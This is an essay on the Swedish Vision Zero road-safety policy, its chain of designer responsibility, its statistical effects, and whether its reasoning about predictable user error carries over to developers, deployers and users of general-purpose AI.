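# Shared responsibility between designers and users for harms from general-purpose AI: what Vision Zero can and cannot teach

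## What does Vision Zero say about who is responsible for harm?

Vision Zero is a road-safety policy that the Swedish parliament adopted in October 1997. Its goal is that no one should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Under the policy, the people who design and run the road system have final responsibility for its safety, because the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who use it will predictably make mistakes. Other countries and many cities have since adopted the policy, some under the name Safe System. Its claim about responsibility might also hold for general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. Judging whether it does requires a fairly exact understanding of what the Swedish policy commits its supporters to.

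### How Sweden arrived at zero

In the mid-1990s about 600 people a year died on Swedish roads, and hospitals admitted between 12,000 and 15,000 injured. Parliament had set goals for road safety since 1982, but only for steady reductions. The law put the duty to avoid accidents on road users and placed no corresponding obligation on those who designed roads and vehicles. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an English extract from the ministry memorandum that prepared the policy, cites the traffic ordinance of the time, which required road users to show the attention and caution that the circumstances called for.

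Rail and aviation had developed on the premise that accidents with serious injuries must not happen, and their safety depended less than road safety did on individuals behaving well. Per billion kilometres travelled, 5.8 car drivers died, compared with 0.07 people on the state railways and none on commercial airlines. Belin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours rail and aviation, since trains and airliners have professional operators and most cars do not.

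The target of zero entered Swedish road policy at a management meeting on 26 January 1995. Ines Uusmann, the minister responsible for infrastructure, asked the heads of the Swedish Road Administration what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Claes Tingvall, the agency's new director of traffic safety, answered "Zero!" Tingvall recalls in *Vision Zero*, a chapter he warns is not an objective history, that the room went quiet. Road administrations weighed safety against mobility and cost, and a target of zero ruled out that trade-off. But Uusmann's background was partly in occupational health and safety, where employers may not sacrifice employees' lives for efficiency, and she wanted to hear more. That evening the director general told Tingvall that he did not expect a director of traffic safety who talked about zero to stay long.

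Tingvall had some reason to think the answer could work in practice. Shortly before the meeting, he had walked past a room where a researcher was presenting a study of roundabouts. Compared with a conventional junction, a roundabout cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90 per cent, but did little or nothing to reduce crashes with minor injuries. Drivers still misjudged one another, but they collided at speeds and angles at which the car could protect them. Whoever chose the type of junction could therefore greatly reduce the risk of death without making drivers more careful.

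Later in 1995 Tingvall presented these ideas at the annual traffic safety conference in Tylösand as if they were already the agency's policy. He had not consulted its regional directors, who were in the audience and were very unhappy. The ministry memorandum followed in early 1997, and then Government Bill 1996/97:137. The state transport research institute objected that the policy would use society's resources poorly. Parliament still adopted the policy on 9 October 1997, with every party in favour, though Tingvall is not sure all the members understood what they were deciding.

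The goal covers deaths and serious injuries only. Crashes as such are acceptable so long as they cause no serious loss of health, a point that Trafikansvarsutredningen's *Ett gemensamt ansvar för trafiksäkerheten* (2000), the report of a government inquiry into responsibility for road safety, takes over from the memorandum. The yardstick for design is then the force that a human body can survive. Tingvall's team turned it into speeds:

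- 30 km/h where cars could hit pedestrians
- 50 km/h at conventional junctions
- 70 km/h on roads without a barrier down the middle
- 100 km/h or more on roads with one

These figures assume a car with good crash protection, occupants who wear seat belts, and a sober driver who keeps to the limit. Drivers do not always meet these conditions, which is one reason the policy had to address rule-breaking. The goal had no date or price attached, and Belin and colleagues thought it neither possible nor particularly meaningful to set either at the time. Swedish road deaths have since more than halved, according to *Vision Zero*, a page by Trafikverket, the national transport administration, but that figure alone does not show how much the policy contributed.

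### The chain of responsibility

Belin and colleagues set out the new division of responsibility in three steps:

1. The designers of the system always have the ultimate responsibility for its design, operation and use, and hence for the level of safety in the whole of it.
2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the designers set.
3. If road users break the rules through a lack of "knowledge, acceptance or ability", or if injuries occur anyway, the designers must take the further steps needed to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

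The third step was controversial, and Tingvall remembers it being added to and removed from the draft in the days before publication. It requires designers to act even when a user has failed. Suppose a driver drifts across the centre line and kills someone coming the other way. The police and the courts may deal with the driver, but the road authority must also ask why there was no barrier between the lanes, and install one. The words about injuries go further, obliging designers to act even where nobody broke a rule. In *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*, Belin and Tillgren describe this as a chain of responsibility that begins and ends with the system designers.

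The English extract omits two expressions from the Swedish text, which Trafikansvarsutredningen reproduces. In the Swedish text, "for example" comes before the lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, so other kinds of failure could also lead to the third step. This matters for people who break rules on purpose. The Swedish text also makes the designers responsible "together" for the system's level of safety, which matters because there are so many of them.

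The bill defines a system designer as any public or private body responsible for designing or running part of the road system, such as roads, vehicles or transport services. It also includes bodies responsible for supporting services such as regulation, education, surveillance, rescue and medical care. The inquiry Trafikansvarsutredningen tried to make this concrete with a list that includes the state and municipalities, firms that make or sell vehicles and their components, firms that plan, build and maintain roads, driving schools, commercial carriers and the companies that hire them. Someone who places an electrical cabinet beside a road is also a system designer, because the cabinet's position and construction can affect how severe a crash is. The same applies to someone who decides on roadside trees or works of art. The inquiry chose not to exclude sole traders, so a self-employed haulier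 is presumably both a system designer and a road user.

Belin and Tillgren remark that the definition excludes hardly anyone except individual road users. If nearly every organisation is responsible, none has a clear instruction, and Sweden's later attempts to write the chain of responsibility into binding law made very little progress.

PIARC's *Safe System*, a chapter in the world road association's safety manual, restates Vision Zero's three-step chain of responsibility for road authorities everywhere. It says explicitly that the system must ultimately protect all road users, "including those who act illegally". Until such a system exists, it says, the focus should be on people who obey the law and on those who could be killed by someone else's offence or error.

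### Two meanings of "responsible"

This can easily sound like moving blame from drivers to engineers. Tingvall met that reaction early on, usually as a worry that citizens would act without any sense of responsibility. Part of the trouble is that "responsibility" has several meanings.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson quotes in full in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. Hart called this role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. The captain got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. A storm can also be responsible in this sense, and the captain blamed the winter storms. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he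 could understand and control what he did, which is capacity responsibility. The courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, which Hart called liability responsibility.

Moral philosophers often keep only two of the four. Causal responsibility is just causation, and capacity is better seen as a precondition for responsibility than a kind of it. Role responsibility becomes *task responsibility* when it is broadened to include informal undertakings, such as a promise to feed a neighbour's cat. Task responsibility is responsibility for seeing that something is done. The moral counterpart of Hart's fourth sense is *blame responsibility*, which is responsibility for something that went wrong and makes a person open to blame. Many writers call these two forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility or, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does,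 prospective and retrospective responsibility.

The term *liability* is best used only for a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm. Someone can be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, Johnson notes, a company may have to pay for the harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe.

Task and blame often fall on the same person. Someone who promised to feed the cat and forgot had the task and is now to blame. On the roads, they more often fall on different people. Suppose a speeding driver kills a child crossing the road on the way to school. The driver is to blame, as a court will say, and now has the task of never speeding there again. Even if the driver keeps to that, the next child is hardly any safer, because someone else will be driving the next car. Preventing the next death takes speed bumps, a traffic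 light or an underpass, which the driver cannot build. The public authority in charge of the road can, so the task is the authority's, whether or not anyone would blame it for the first death.

The authority may still be blamed later, if it does nothing and a second child dies. Nihlén Fahlquist (2006), in *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero*, makes potential blame part of the definition of forward-looking responsibility. The blame becomes actual when the responsible party fails to bring about the expected result. On her reading, Vision Zero leaves individual road users with their backward-looking responsibility and some of the forward-looking kind, and gives system designers an explicit forward-looking responsibility as well.

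This kind of addition is possible because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that the parties must divide. Suppose two motorists speed into the same crossing and collide, and the crash would have happened even if only one of them had been speeding. Neither can halve their blame by pointing out that the other was speeding too. Tasks work in much the same way. A municipality that makes a road safer makes careful driving easier, but drivers are still responsible for driving carefully. Where tasks do divide, an arrangement between the parties explains why, as when two siblings look after a parent in alternate weeks. Money is the exception, because a victim's loss is a single sum and whatever one party pays towards it, the others need not. Disputes about liability therefore tend to look zero-sum even where the underlying responsibilities are not.

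### Developers, deployers and users of AI

In general-purpose AI, the *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and releases it or offers access to it. The usual example is a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise, translate and program on request. The *deployer* uses the model in a product or in its own operations, as a bank does when it builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The *user* is the person who types the question. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when it runs a chatbot on its own model. The developer is roughly like a vehicle manufacturer and the deployer like a haulage firm, both of which are system designers under the Swedish definition.

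Users can fail in three ways, which the rest of the argument must distinguish. The first is *user error*, a mistake by someone who doesn't intend to cause harm or break the rules. For example, a driver looks left, overlooks a cyclist on the right and pulls out. Similarly, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, gets a confident but wrong answer and gives that dose.

A *knowing violation* is a deliberate breach of the rules without intending to hurt anyone. A driver who is late for work and drives at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone commits one. So does a hospital employee who pastes patients' records into a public chatbot, against the hospital's rules, to draft discharge letters faster.

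*Malicious misuse* means using a system in order to cause harm. Examples include a driver steering a van into a crowd and a scammer using an AI model to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings.

The Swedish wording fits the first two quite well. Errors come from a lack of knowledge or ability. The speeding driver knows the limit but does not accept it, which is presumably what "acceptance" was meant to cover. Among the first measures that Tingvall's team proposed were seat-belt reminders and alcohol interlocks, which keep a drunk driver from starting the car. The man in the van may have all the knowledge and ability he needs, and he wants to cause the deaths that the rules exist to prevent. The "for example" in the Swedish text means that the list could include him, but the reasoning behind the policy began from the observation that people make mistakes, which does not describe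 a deliberate attack.

Vision Zero gives designers the final responsibility for harm because users will predictably fail. Does this principle hold for general-purpose AI when users make mistakes, and how much of it still applies when they intend harm?

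## Why should a designer answer for a user's predictable mistake?

That people predictably make mistakes does not by itself show that someone else must do something about them. Pupils predictably misspell words, and nobody holds the makers of pencils responsible. The reasoning behind Vision Zero needs several more steps:

1. People err at a fairly steady rate.
2. Telling them to be more careful changes that rate little.
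3. Designers can change what happens when people err.
4. Whoever can prevent grave harm at an acceptable cost has the task of doing so.
5. Therefore the task of preventing grave harm from users' errors falls on designers.

The first three steps are factual claims, and the fourth is a moral claim. Most of them need some revision before they can support the conclusion.

### How steady is human error?

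The claim that mistakes are steady applies to a whole population. Nobody knows which driver will overlook a cyclist tomorrow, but we can predict roughly how many drivers in a country will do so in a year. Industrial safety experts once hoped to prevent accidents by finding accident-prone workers and dealing with them individually. This worked poorly because careless people were not the only ones who had accidents.

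Even careful people make mistakes. In 1978 the British psychologists Howarth and Repetto-Wright compared official accounts of accidents to child pedestrians with the way children crossed roads. The most common explanation in police reports was that the child "ran heedlessly into the road". But the children the psychologists observed were highly aware of the traffic and often afraid of it. They sometimes misjudged a car's speed, or missed one car because they were watching another. Telling a frightened child to pay attention is unlikely to prevent either mistake.

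The claim that exhortation changes little is too strong. Many people once thought drunk driving acceptable although it was illegal, and as that attitude changed, the police found it easier to act. Licences, speed limits and drink-driving laws greatly reduced road casualties well before 1997. But a lot of bad driving persists. *Saving lives in road traffic* (Nihlén Fahlquist, 2009) reports that about half of Swedish car drivers exceeded the speed limit, and that about 150 of the country's 400 to 500 road deaths a year would not have happened if all of them had stopped. Speeding is a knowing violation, not an error, but the figures are relevant to both. They show how much safer the roads would be if drivers obeyed the rules, and that decades of limits and fines had not made them do so. Nihlén Fahlquist also notes that lawyers and philosophers easily slip from saying that something is prohibited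 to assuming that it has been prevented.

So the argument's second step needs only the claim that a large and predictable amount of failure remains after reasonable efforts to educate people and enforce the rules.

### What counts as the cause of a crash

Even when a person's mistake causes a crash, the mistake may not be the easiest thing to fix. Traffic researchers often state that human error causes 90 or 95 per cent of crashes, which seems to suggest that safety work should concentrate on drivers. Roger Johansson, writing about Vision Zero in 2009, accepted the figure of 95 per cent but replied, as a slogan rather than a measurement, that 95 per cent of the solutions lie in changing roads, streets or vehicles.

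The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that even the first number describes a fact about crashes. Every crash has many causal factors, and people pick one as "the cause" according to their purposes and expectations. A bacteriologist will say that a bacterium causes cholera, and an epidemiologist will say that bad sanitation does. Both are right, but a doctor treating a patient needs the first answer, while a city trying to prevent the next outbreak needs the second.

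People tend to pick human actions over physical conditions as the cause of a harm, and unusual actions over normal ones. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a bend, one keeping to the left and the other to the right. In Kent people would blame the driver who kept right, and in France the driver who kept left, although the physical events would be the same.

Hansson's best example is a chainsaw with a very strong motor. The user controls its speed by pressing a handle, and if the handle goes all the way down, the chain runs too fast for anyone to control. A gauge shows when the user is pressing too hard, and the law forbids going past certain marks on it. Hundreds of people still die every year. Hansson has put this case to many audiences and has never met anyone who blamed the users. His listeners blame the saw and think the manufacturer should urgently fit a speed limiter.

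A car is like the saw, with the accelerator as the handle and the speedometer as the gauge. Hundreds of thousands of people die each year, and most people blame the drivers. Hansson concludes that the difference in blame comes from convention, because nothing in the mechanics explains it.

Cars may have a good reason to be fast, but engineers can build limiters that adapt to the local speed limit. A single top speed would do little, because a speed that is safe on a motorway is lethal outside a school. The 180 km/h cap that one carmaker announced in 2019, for example, does not affect a driver doing 70 where the limit is 50. The traffic researcher Christer Hydén has reported estimates, from experiments with speed-limiting devices, that compulsory limiters could cut road deaths by about 25 to 50 per cent. Because such a remedy is available, the car looks much more like the saw.

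Drivers may still be at fault, but "drivers cause crashes" no longer settles who should act, so it is not an argument against giving designers the task. In *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, Lie and Tingvall (2024) recommend that road-safety experts stop using the term "causation". They worry that the search for single causes draws attention to the road user and away from robust measures such as roundabouts, median barriers and relevant speed limits. Their recommendation probably goes too far, since an engineer must know something about causes to know that a barrier will work. It would be enough to stop searching for a single cause.

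This way of thinking is old in workplaces. Since at least the 1970s, writers on forklift safety have sorted accidents into types and asked which design change would make each type rarer or less serious, rather than looking for culprits. A forklift, like a car, is a heavy vehicle that a fallible person drives among pedestrians. Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* lists working life alongside rail, shipping and aviation as fields where nobody accepts fatal accidents. Air, sea and rail transport also have their own accident investigation branches, according to *Models and methods for collision analysis*, while critics have faulted road crash investigation for its focus on drivers.

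The comparison is imperfect because a warehouse employer buys the forklifts, lays out the aisles and trains the staff, while nobody has that much control over a public road. The forklift example shows that design can do a great deal, but not that any single designer of the road system could do it.

There is also direct evidence that design changes behaviour that rules had failed to change. In 2006, Krafft and colleagues reported on the seat-belt use of 3,000 Swedish drivers. In cars without a seat-belt reminder, 82.3 per cent wore a belt, compared with 93.0 per cent in cars with a mild reminder and 98.9 per cent in cars with a full one. People who own cars with reminders may be more careful anyway, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

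### From being able to help to having the task

The moral step is that the power to prevent grave harm brings the task of preventing it. Howarth and Repetto-Wright reasoned in a very similar way when they concluded that drivers were at least as responsible as children for accidents to child pedestrians, because drivers had the greatest power to reduce them. But they would not extend this reasoning to the people who build roads. They thought bridges and underpasses were too expensive. They also thought that relying on such measures amounted to saying that no one was to blame, which confuses blame for an accident with the task of preventing it.

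In Nihlén Fahlquist's forward-looking reading of Vision Zero, designers ask only what they can do about the general problem, given that many road users will not do their part. She calls this more realistic than the older approach and thinks it works best where a technical device can solve the general problem.

Ability alone is a weak reason to give someone a task, though. A rich stranger could pay for an underpass, but few people would say that the stranger must. Designers differ from the stranger because they decide how dangerous the system is, and many of them profit from it. Abebe (2023), in *Ethical Issues in the Adoption and Implementation of Vision Zero Policies*, applies this idea to driving in low-income countries, where the people who decide on the risk and gain most from cars impose a serious danger on others who neither benefit nor have any say. Abebe argues that the first group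 therefore owes the second effective protection, compensation for victims, and an effort to find out more about the risks. This gives the fourth step a better basis, since designers have the task both because they can prevent the harm and because they helped create the danger.

Designers do not always think they should answer for users' predictable mistakes. Van der Burg and Van Gorp found that engineers who designed truck trailers thought their responsibility ended with obeying traffic law and making a strong, economical product. The engineers did not think they had to look for safety improvements that the law did not require. If a policy does not state this task explicitly, people who could do it may never notice that it is theirs.

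The phrase "at an acceptable cost" is the vaguest part of the argument. Nihlén Fahlquist considers whether people have a right not to face the risk of death in traffic. An absolute right would end road traffic as it exists. A weaker right would be to live in a society that has done everything practically and economically possible to reduce the risk, but she concedes it is hard to say what that includes.

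### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists have a more exact answer. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the main function of accident law is to minimise the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. He concluded that the law should find the "cheapest cost avoider" and make that party responsible. The idea became very influential, as Posner acknowledges in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), an otherwise rather critical reassessment.

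Suppose 100,000 people own the dangerous chainsaw. Each owner could take a safety course for €100, or the manufacturer could fit a limiter to each saw for €5. Either would prevent the same injuries, but the courses would cost €10 million in total and the limiters €500,000. The manufacturer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, and if it has to pay for the injuries, it will fit the limiters out of self-interest.

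How much should a party spend? The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. If *P* is the probability of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of adequate precautions, a party that fails to take them is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Applying this to deaths requires a money value for *L*, which economists infer from how people treat small risks. Posner explains that if people demand $500 to accept a one in ten thousand risk of death, the implied value of a life is $500 divided by 0.0001, or $5 million. Estimates from American studies ranged from about $4 million to $9 million, with a median of $7 million.

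The formula requires a road authority to build a $5 million barrier that would prevent one death over its lifetime. If the same barrier would cost $10 million, the authority may leave the road as it is and has done nothing wrong.

The moral and economic arguments disagree about whether cost can make a death acceptable. For Tingvall, every opportunity to save lives must be taken unless a more cost-effective measure would give the same safety benefit, so cost only helps to choose between remedies. An authority with a limited budget might still postpone the $10 million barrier and spend the money on a more dangerous road. Under Vision Zero, it would still be obliged to prevent the remaining deaths, whereas on Calabresi's view it would have found the right number of deaths. Abebe argues that the two approaches can work together if officials treat the results of cost-benefit analysis as temporary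 compromises for as long as people keep dying.

Calabresi and Vision Zero also differ about users. Sometimes the cheapest cost avoider is the person who gets hurt. Calabresi suggested that careless pedestrians should receive compensation for their injuries but also pay a "tort fine", an idea Posner considers impractical. Under Vision Zero, a pedestrian's carelessness is instead a reason for the designers to act.

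Calabresi's approach also differs in that it is about who should bear a loss. Under his economic argument, a company need only pay its victims if that is cheaper than redesigning its product. But if the company is responsible for preventing grave injuries, and could have prevented these at an acceptable cost, paying for them afterwards does not fulfil that responsibility.

Finding the cheapest cost avoider can be difficult. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test for strict liability that requires less calculation by courts. A court need only ask which party was better placed to compare the costs of the accident with the costs of avoiding it. That party will often be a manufacturer, which may hear about thousands of accidents while each user knows of one or two.

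But the threat of liability can produce too little care when either party could have prevented the accident. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows this with a mathematical model. In one of its examples, a producer could make a dangerous product safer, or the user could handle it more cautiously. Suppose that neither knows the other's costs, so neither can tell whom a court would hold liable. If either takes care, no accident happens and neither is liable. Each pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other.

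Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that an ideal regulator could avoid this by fining parties who neglect their precautions, whether or not an accident follows. Under Vision Zero, designers face no fines, but they know in advance that they must act. That should make them less tempted to wait for users to become more careful. It does less to keep road authorities and carmakers from being tempted to wait for each other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model also covers only cases where one party's care makes the other's unnecessary, whereas on most roads both a barrier and an attentive driver are worth having.

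### Accepting risks and overriding choices

Some critics argue that designers have little to put right because road users have accepted the risk. The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk compares driving with skiing, fishing and swimming. These activities kill a fair number of people every year, but few people call for regulating them because participants take part knowingly. For most drivers, the road is also part of private life, so aviation and the workplace are poor comparisons. Richard Allsop, a British transport researcher, adds that people travel to meet their needs and live full lives, and that some risk of death in doing so is not unacceptable in principle.

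The comparison holds for some road users. Someone who takes up motorcycling after thinking about the danger has chosen a risk of injury that one estimate puts at about ten times that of travelling by car. But most people who die on the roads had no safer way to get to work or school. Even people who seek out danger rarely want the danger itself. A bungee jumper would choose a stronger cord if the jump were otherwise the same. And a pedestrian has not agreed to anyone else's speeding. Abebe objects to risks of this kind, which fall on people who have no say in them. At most, the critics have shown that designers owe less to adults who knowingly endanger only themselves.

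A related complaint is that designing out bad choices is paternalistic, that it restricts people for their own good. Elvebakk points out that a technical block goes further than a law. A driver can still break a speeding law and risk a fine, but a speed limiter takes that choice away. She is right that this is a real loss of freedom, but it is not paternalism if its purpose is to protect other people. John Stuart Mill, the classic opponent of paternalism, accepted interference that prevents harm to others, and his principle covers speed limiters and alcohol interlocks.

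Laws that require drivers to wear seat belts and motorcyclists to wear helmets are harder to defend in this way. One argument is that other people end up paying the medical bills, but the philosopher Gerald Dworkin observed that compulsory insurance would cover those. Most people still think helmet laws are reasonable, and the liberal philosopher Joel Feinberg called them an embarrassment for liberals. Anyone who defends these laws should probably admit that they accept a little paternalism.

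The complaint that safety measures limit freedom is much weaker when the measures deal with mistakes. A driver who drifts across the centre line did not choose to, so a barrier that stops the car overrides no decision. For user error in the strict sense, good design usually helps people do what they were trying to do. The conflict with freedom begins when users knowingly break the rules, because then they want what the design prevents.

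### Do protected people take less care?

Ekelund, an early critic of Vision Zero, feared that it would make people careless. He argued that when a government requires bicycle helmets, it signals that it has already looked into the risks, so people may conclude that anything still legal is safe. The claim is hard to believe in this general form, because it implies that seat-belt laws make people more willing to climb rickety ladders. Ekelund offers no evidence of such an effect.

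It is more plausible that people take less care in the activity that has become safer, which researchers call risk compensation. Posner mentions a possible workplace example. Calabresi had asserted that workers' compensation, which pays injured employees whether or not anyone was at fault, made an "enormous" difference to the number of accidents. Later research left it unclear whether it made any systematic difference, and some of it suggests that injuries may even have increased because workers became less careful. Posner also cites studies finding that liability for negligence reduced car accidents. Both findings suggest that people respond when someone else bears the consequences of their carelessness. But compensating workers for injuries differs from preventing injuries with a barrier, and even a well-insured worker has strong reason to avoid getting hurt.

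The objection that people compensate for safety measures by taking more risks matters most for measures with modest benefits. If a design cuts the risk of death by a share *r*, dangerous events must become 1/(1 − *r*) times as frequent to bring deaths back to the old level. The roundabouts in the study that impressed Tingvall cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90 per cent, so drivers would have to become over ten times as dangerous to cancel the gain. Roundabouts do tend to have more crashes than junctions with traffic lights, but far fewer deaths and serious injuries. Speed limiters cut deaths by 25 per cent on the lower estimate, so a rise of a third in the remaining danger would cancel their benefit.

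A designer's responsibility also depends on what the device does. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist distinguish systems that take over part of the driver's job throughout the journey from devices that check something once and then leave the driver alone. Pilots who became used to automatic safety systems grew inattentive and complacent, and a collision-avoidance system in a car could have a similar effect. A seat-belt reminder, or a device that only checks whether the driver is sober before the engine starts, still leaves all the driving to the driver, so it gives no similar reason to relax. Designers who automate a task should expect people to stop watching it, and should design for that inattention as they would for any other predictable mistake.

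### What the argument needs

After these repairs the argument does not make designers responsible for everything that goes wrong, and it leaves users with their own duty to take care. It gives designers a task when four conditions hold, none of them peculiar to roads:

1. The failure is predictable. Nobody has to know who will make the mistake or when, but designers must be able to foresee what kind of mistake it will be and roughly how common.
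2. A designer has control. Someone must be able to change the outcome by changing the system, as a road authority can by replacing a junction. Where control is spread over many organisations, they also have to settle who does what.
3. The remedy is affordable. Its cost includes lost freedom and usefulness as well as money, and any new carelessness counts against its benefit.
4. The harm is grave enough to justify the remedy. Vision Zero draws this line at death and serious injury, and lets people go on denting their cars.

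## Has Vision Zero made roads safer?

Road deaths in Sweden have fallen by more than 60 per cent since parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997. They had already fallen by more than half in the previous 28 years, so the later fall does not by itself show that the policy worked. Judging the policy means estimating how many people would have died without it. Researchers can make this kind of estimate fairly well for speed cameras or one type of junction, but doing so for a national policy is much harder.

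### Sweden before and after 1997

In 2025, 203 people died on Swedish roads, according to official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). That was the lowest number since the Second World War, and the second lowest was 204 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Kurzy.cz's *EU road fatalities decrease by 2.2% in 2024* puts Sweden's 2024 rate at 20 deaths per million inhabitants, the lowest in the EU, where the average was 44. Preliminary figures in the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* put Sweden's rate at 20 again in 2025.

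| Year | Official deaths | Includes suicides? | Includes deaths from illness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,275 | No, in principle | No, in principle |
| 1997 | 541 | Yes | Yes |
| 2003 | 529 | Yes | No |
| 2010 | 266 | No | No |
| 2019 | about 220 | No | No |
| 2025 | 203 | No | No |

The figures up to 2010 come from Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015). The 2019 figure is inferred from the EU's target of halving that year's deaths by 2030. *Analysis of Road Safety Trends 2022* (Hurtig, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) gives Sweden's target as at most 110 deaths.

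The official numbers overstate the fall in road deaths because Sweden changed what it counts. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025 Kvalitetsdeklaration* (2026) reports that from 1994 to 2002 the statistics included suicides and people who died of something other than the crash, mostly illness. Sweden stopped counting deaths from other causes in 2003 and suicides in 2010. Between 1997 and 2010 the official number fell by 51 per cent, from 541 to 266. With accidents and suicides counted in both years, it fell by 44 per cent, from 507 to 283.

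One way to look for an effect is to compare the 28 years on either side of 1997. If deaths go from *N*₀ to *N*₁ over 28 years, the average yearly decline is

1 − (*N*₁ / *N*₀)^(1/28).

Sweden's road deaths fell by an average of 3.0 per cent a year between 1969 and 1997, from 1,275 to 541, and by 3.4 per cent a year between 1997 and 2025, from 541 to 203. The slight acceleration disappears if the 34 illness cases are removed from the 1997 figure, which makes the rate 3.2 per cent in both periods. The 1997 figure also includes suicides, while the 2025 figure does not, so the later decline is overstated. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* lists 21 road suicides for 2024. If there were about 20 in 2025, including them would lower the later rate from 3.2 to 2.9 per cent.

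Results are less stable over shorter periods. With 13 years on each side of adoption, and accidents and suicides counted from 1997 on, deaths fell by 3.5 per cent a year before adoption and 4.4 per cent a year after it. With 14 years on each side, the figures are 3.0 and 2.8 per cent. The faster decline shifts from after adoption to before it because 2010 had unusually few deaths and 2011 did not. Hurtig and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change the yearly number of deaths by as much as 15 per cent.

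The long fall in road deaths did not visibly speed up after the adoption of Vision Zero in 1997, but the policy may still have saved many lives. Drink-driving laws and speed limits had already brought large gains, and if those gains were running out, deaths might have levelled off without new measures. Some of the later fall, however, would have happened anyway, because people were still benefiting from cars designed long before 1997. Hurtig and colleagues note that a new vehicle safety system can take up to 30 years to have its full effect on the roads.

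The timing within the later period is more informative. Road deaths, including suicides, numbered 507 in 1997, 564 in 2000 and 529 in 2003, then fell by an average of 8.5 per cent a year to 283 in 2010. *Innovation and long-term planning in public policy* (Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues, 2023) summarises research which found that Vision Zero led to new speed limits and extensive use of speed cameras only after about ten years. We should expect a delay like this if lives are saved by construction and enforcement rather than by a vote in parliament. However, the steepest part of the fall also coincided with the financial crisis, and recessions tend to reduce road deaths.

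Comparing Sweden with its neighbours removes some of these shared influences, but the evidence is still inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2024, road deaths fell by 17 per cent in the EU and by 21 per cent in Sweden. But the EU is also aiming for zero road deaths by 2050, so it doesn't show what happens without that goal. Figures that start before the policy did can also overstate its effect. *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (2023) introduces the policy with Sweden's 66 per cent fall in deaths between 1990 and 2015, but roughly half of that fall had already happened by 1997, when Sweden adopted Vision Zero.

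### Targets met and missed

Vision Zero has no deadline, but Sweden sets interim targets. The target for 2020 was at most 220 road deaths, and Sweden met it with 204. The pandemic probably helped, since deaths were back up to 227 in 2022 and 229 in 2023.

Sweden's next target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, half the average for 2017 to 2019. Hurtig and colleagues calculated that Sweden needed to have no more than 211 deaths in 2022 to be on course. A steady fall from there would have meant about 180 in 2025, so that year's record low of 203 was still too high. Deaths now have to fall by about 8 per cent a year to reach 133, and by over 11 per cent a year to reach the EU target of 110. Sweden managed 8 per cent a year between 2003 and 2010, but from a much higher starting point.

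Far less is known about serious injuries, the other half of the goal. In 2014 the police reported 2,395 serious injuries, while hospitals admitted 8,101 people for at least 24 hours after road accidents. For cyclists the police figure was 8 per cent of the hospital figure, because many cyclists fall without anyone calling the police. Trafikanalys therefore focuses its official tables on deaths. Pedestrians who slip on an icy pavement do not count as road casualties, although the road agency has a separate target for them.

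### What individual measures do

The 2+1 road is the measure most closely associated with Vision Zero in Sweden. Engineers take a wide two-lane road, mark out three lanes and run a steel cable barrier between the two directions. The middle lane serves one direction for a kilometre or two and then the other, so drivers can overtake without facing oncoming traffic. A driver who falls asleep and drifts left hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry. In Swedish evaluations, deaths on converted roads fell by around three-quarters.

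The pattern of deaths across the country fits this. In 2022, 86 per cent of traffic on national roads with limits of 90 to 120 km/h was on roads with a median barrier. The share falls to 65 per cent when roads with a limit of 80 are included, so most traffic at 80 has no barrier. Deaths in 2025 were most common on roads with limits of 70 and 80 km/h, and few people died on the fastest roads. These are counts, not rates, and a lot of driving happens at 70 and 80, but without barriers one would expect the fastest roads to do much worse.

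Roundabouts show a similar contrast. In the 2014 statistics, ordinary junctions had 44 deaths and 602 serious injuries, or one death for every 14 serious injuries. Roundabouts had one death and 75 serious injuries. A single death is too few for a reliable ratio, and some of the difference may be because roundabouts are more common where traffic is slow. But the difference is consistent with the study that impressed Tingvall in the 1990s.

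Seat-belt reminders greatly increase belt use. In the study by Krafft and colleagues, 17.7 per cent of drivers were unbelted in cars without a reminder. In cars with a full reminder, the share was 1.1 per cent, which is 94 per cent lower. But the study did not measure deaths.

*Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), a study of speed cameras in New York, has the best research design. The city installed 2,000 cameras in stages between 2014 and 2023, so the researchers could compare the change in crashes at places that had just received a camera with the change over the same period at places that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects the whole city, such as bad weather or a pandemic. Using records of 700,000 collisions and 200,000 injuries, the researchers found that a camera reduced collisions by an average of 5 per cent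 a month and injuries by 2.5 per cent. Over seven months this added up to 30 per cent fewer collisions and 16 per cent fewer injuries.

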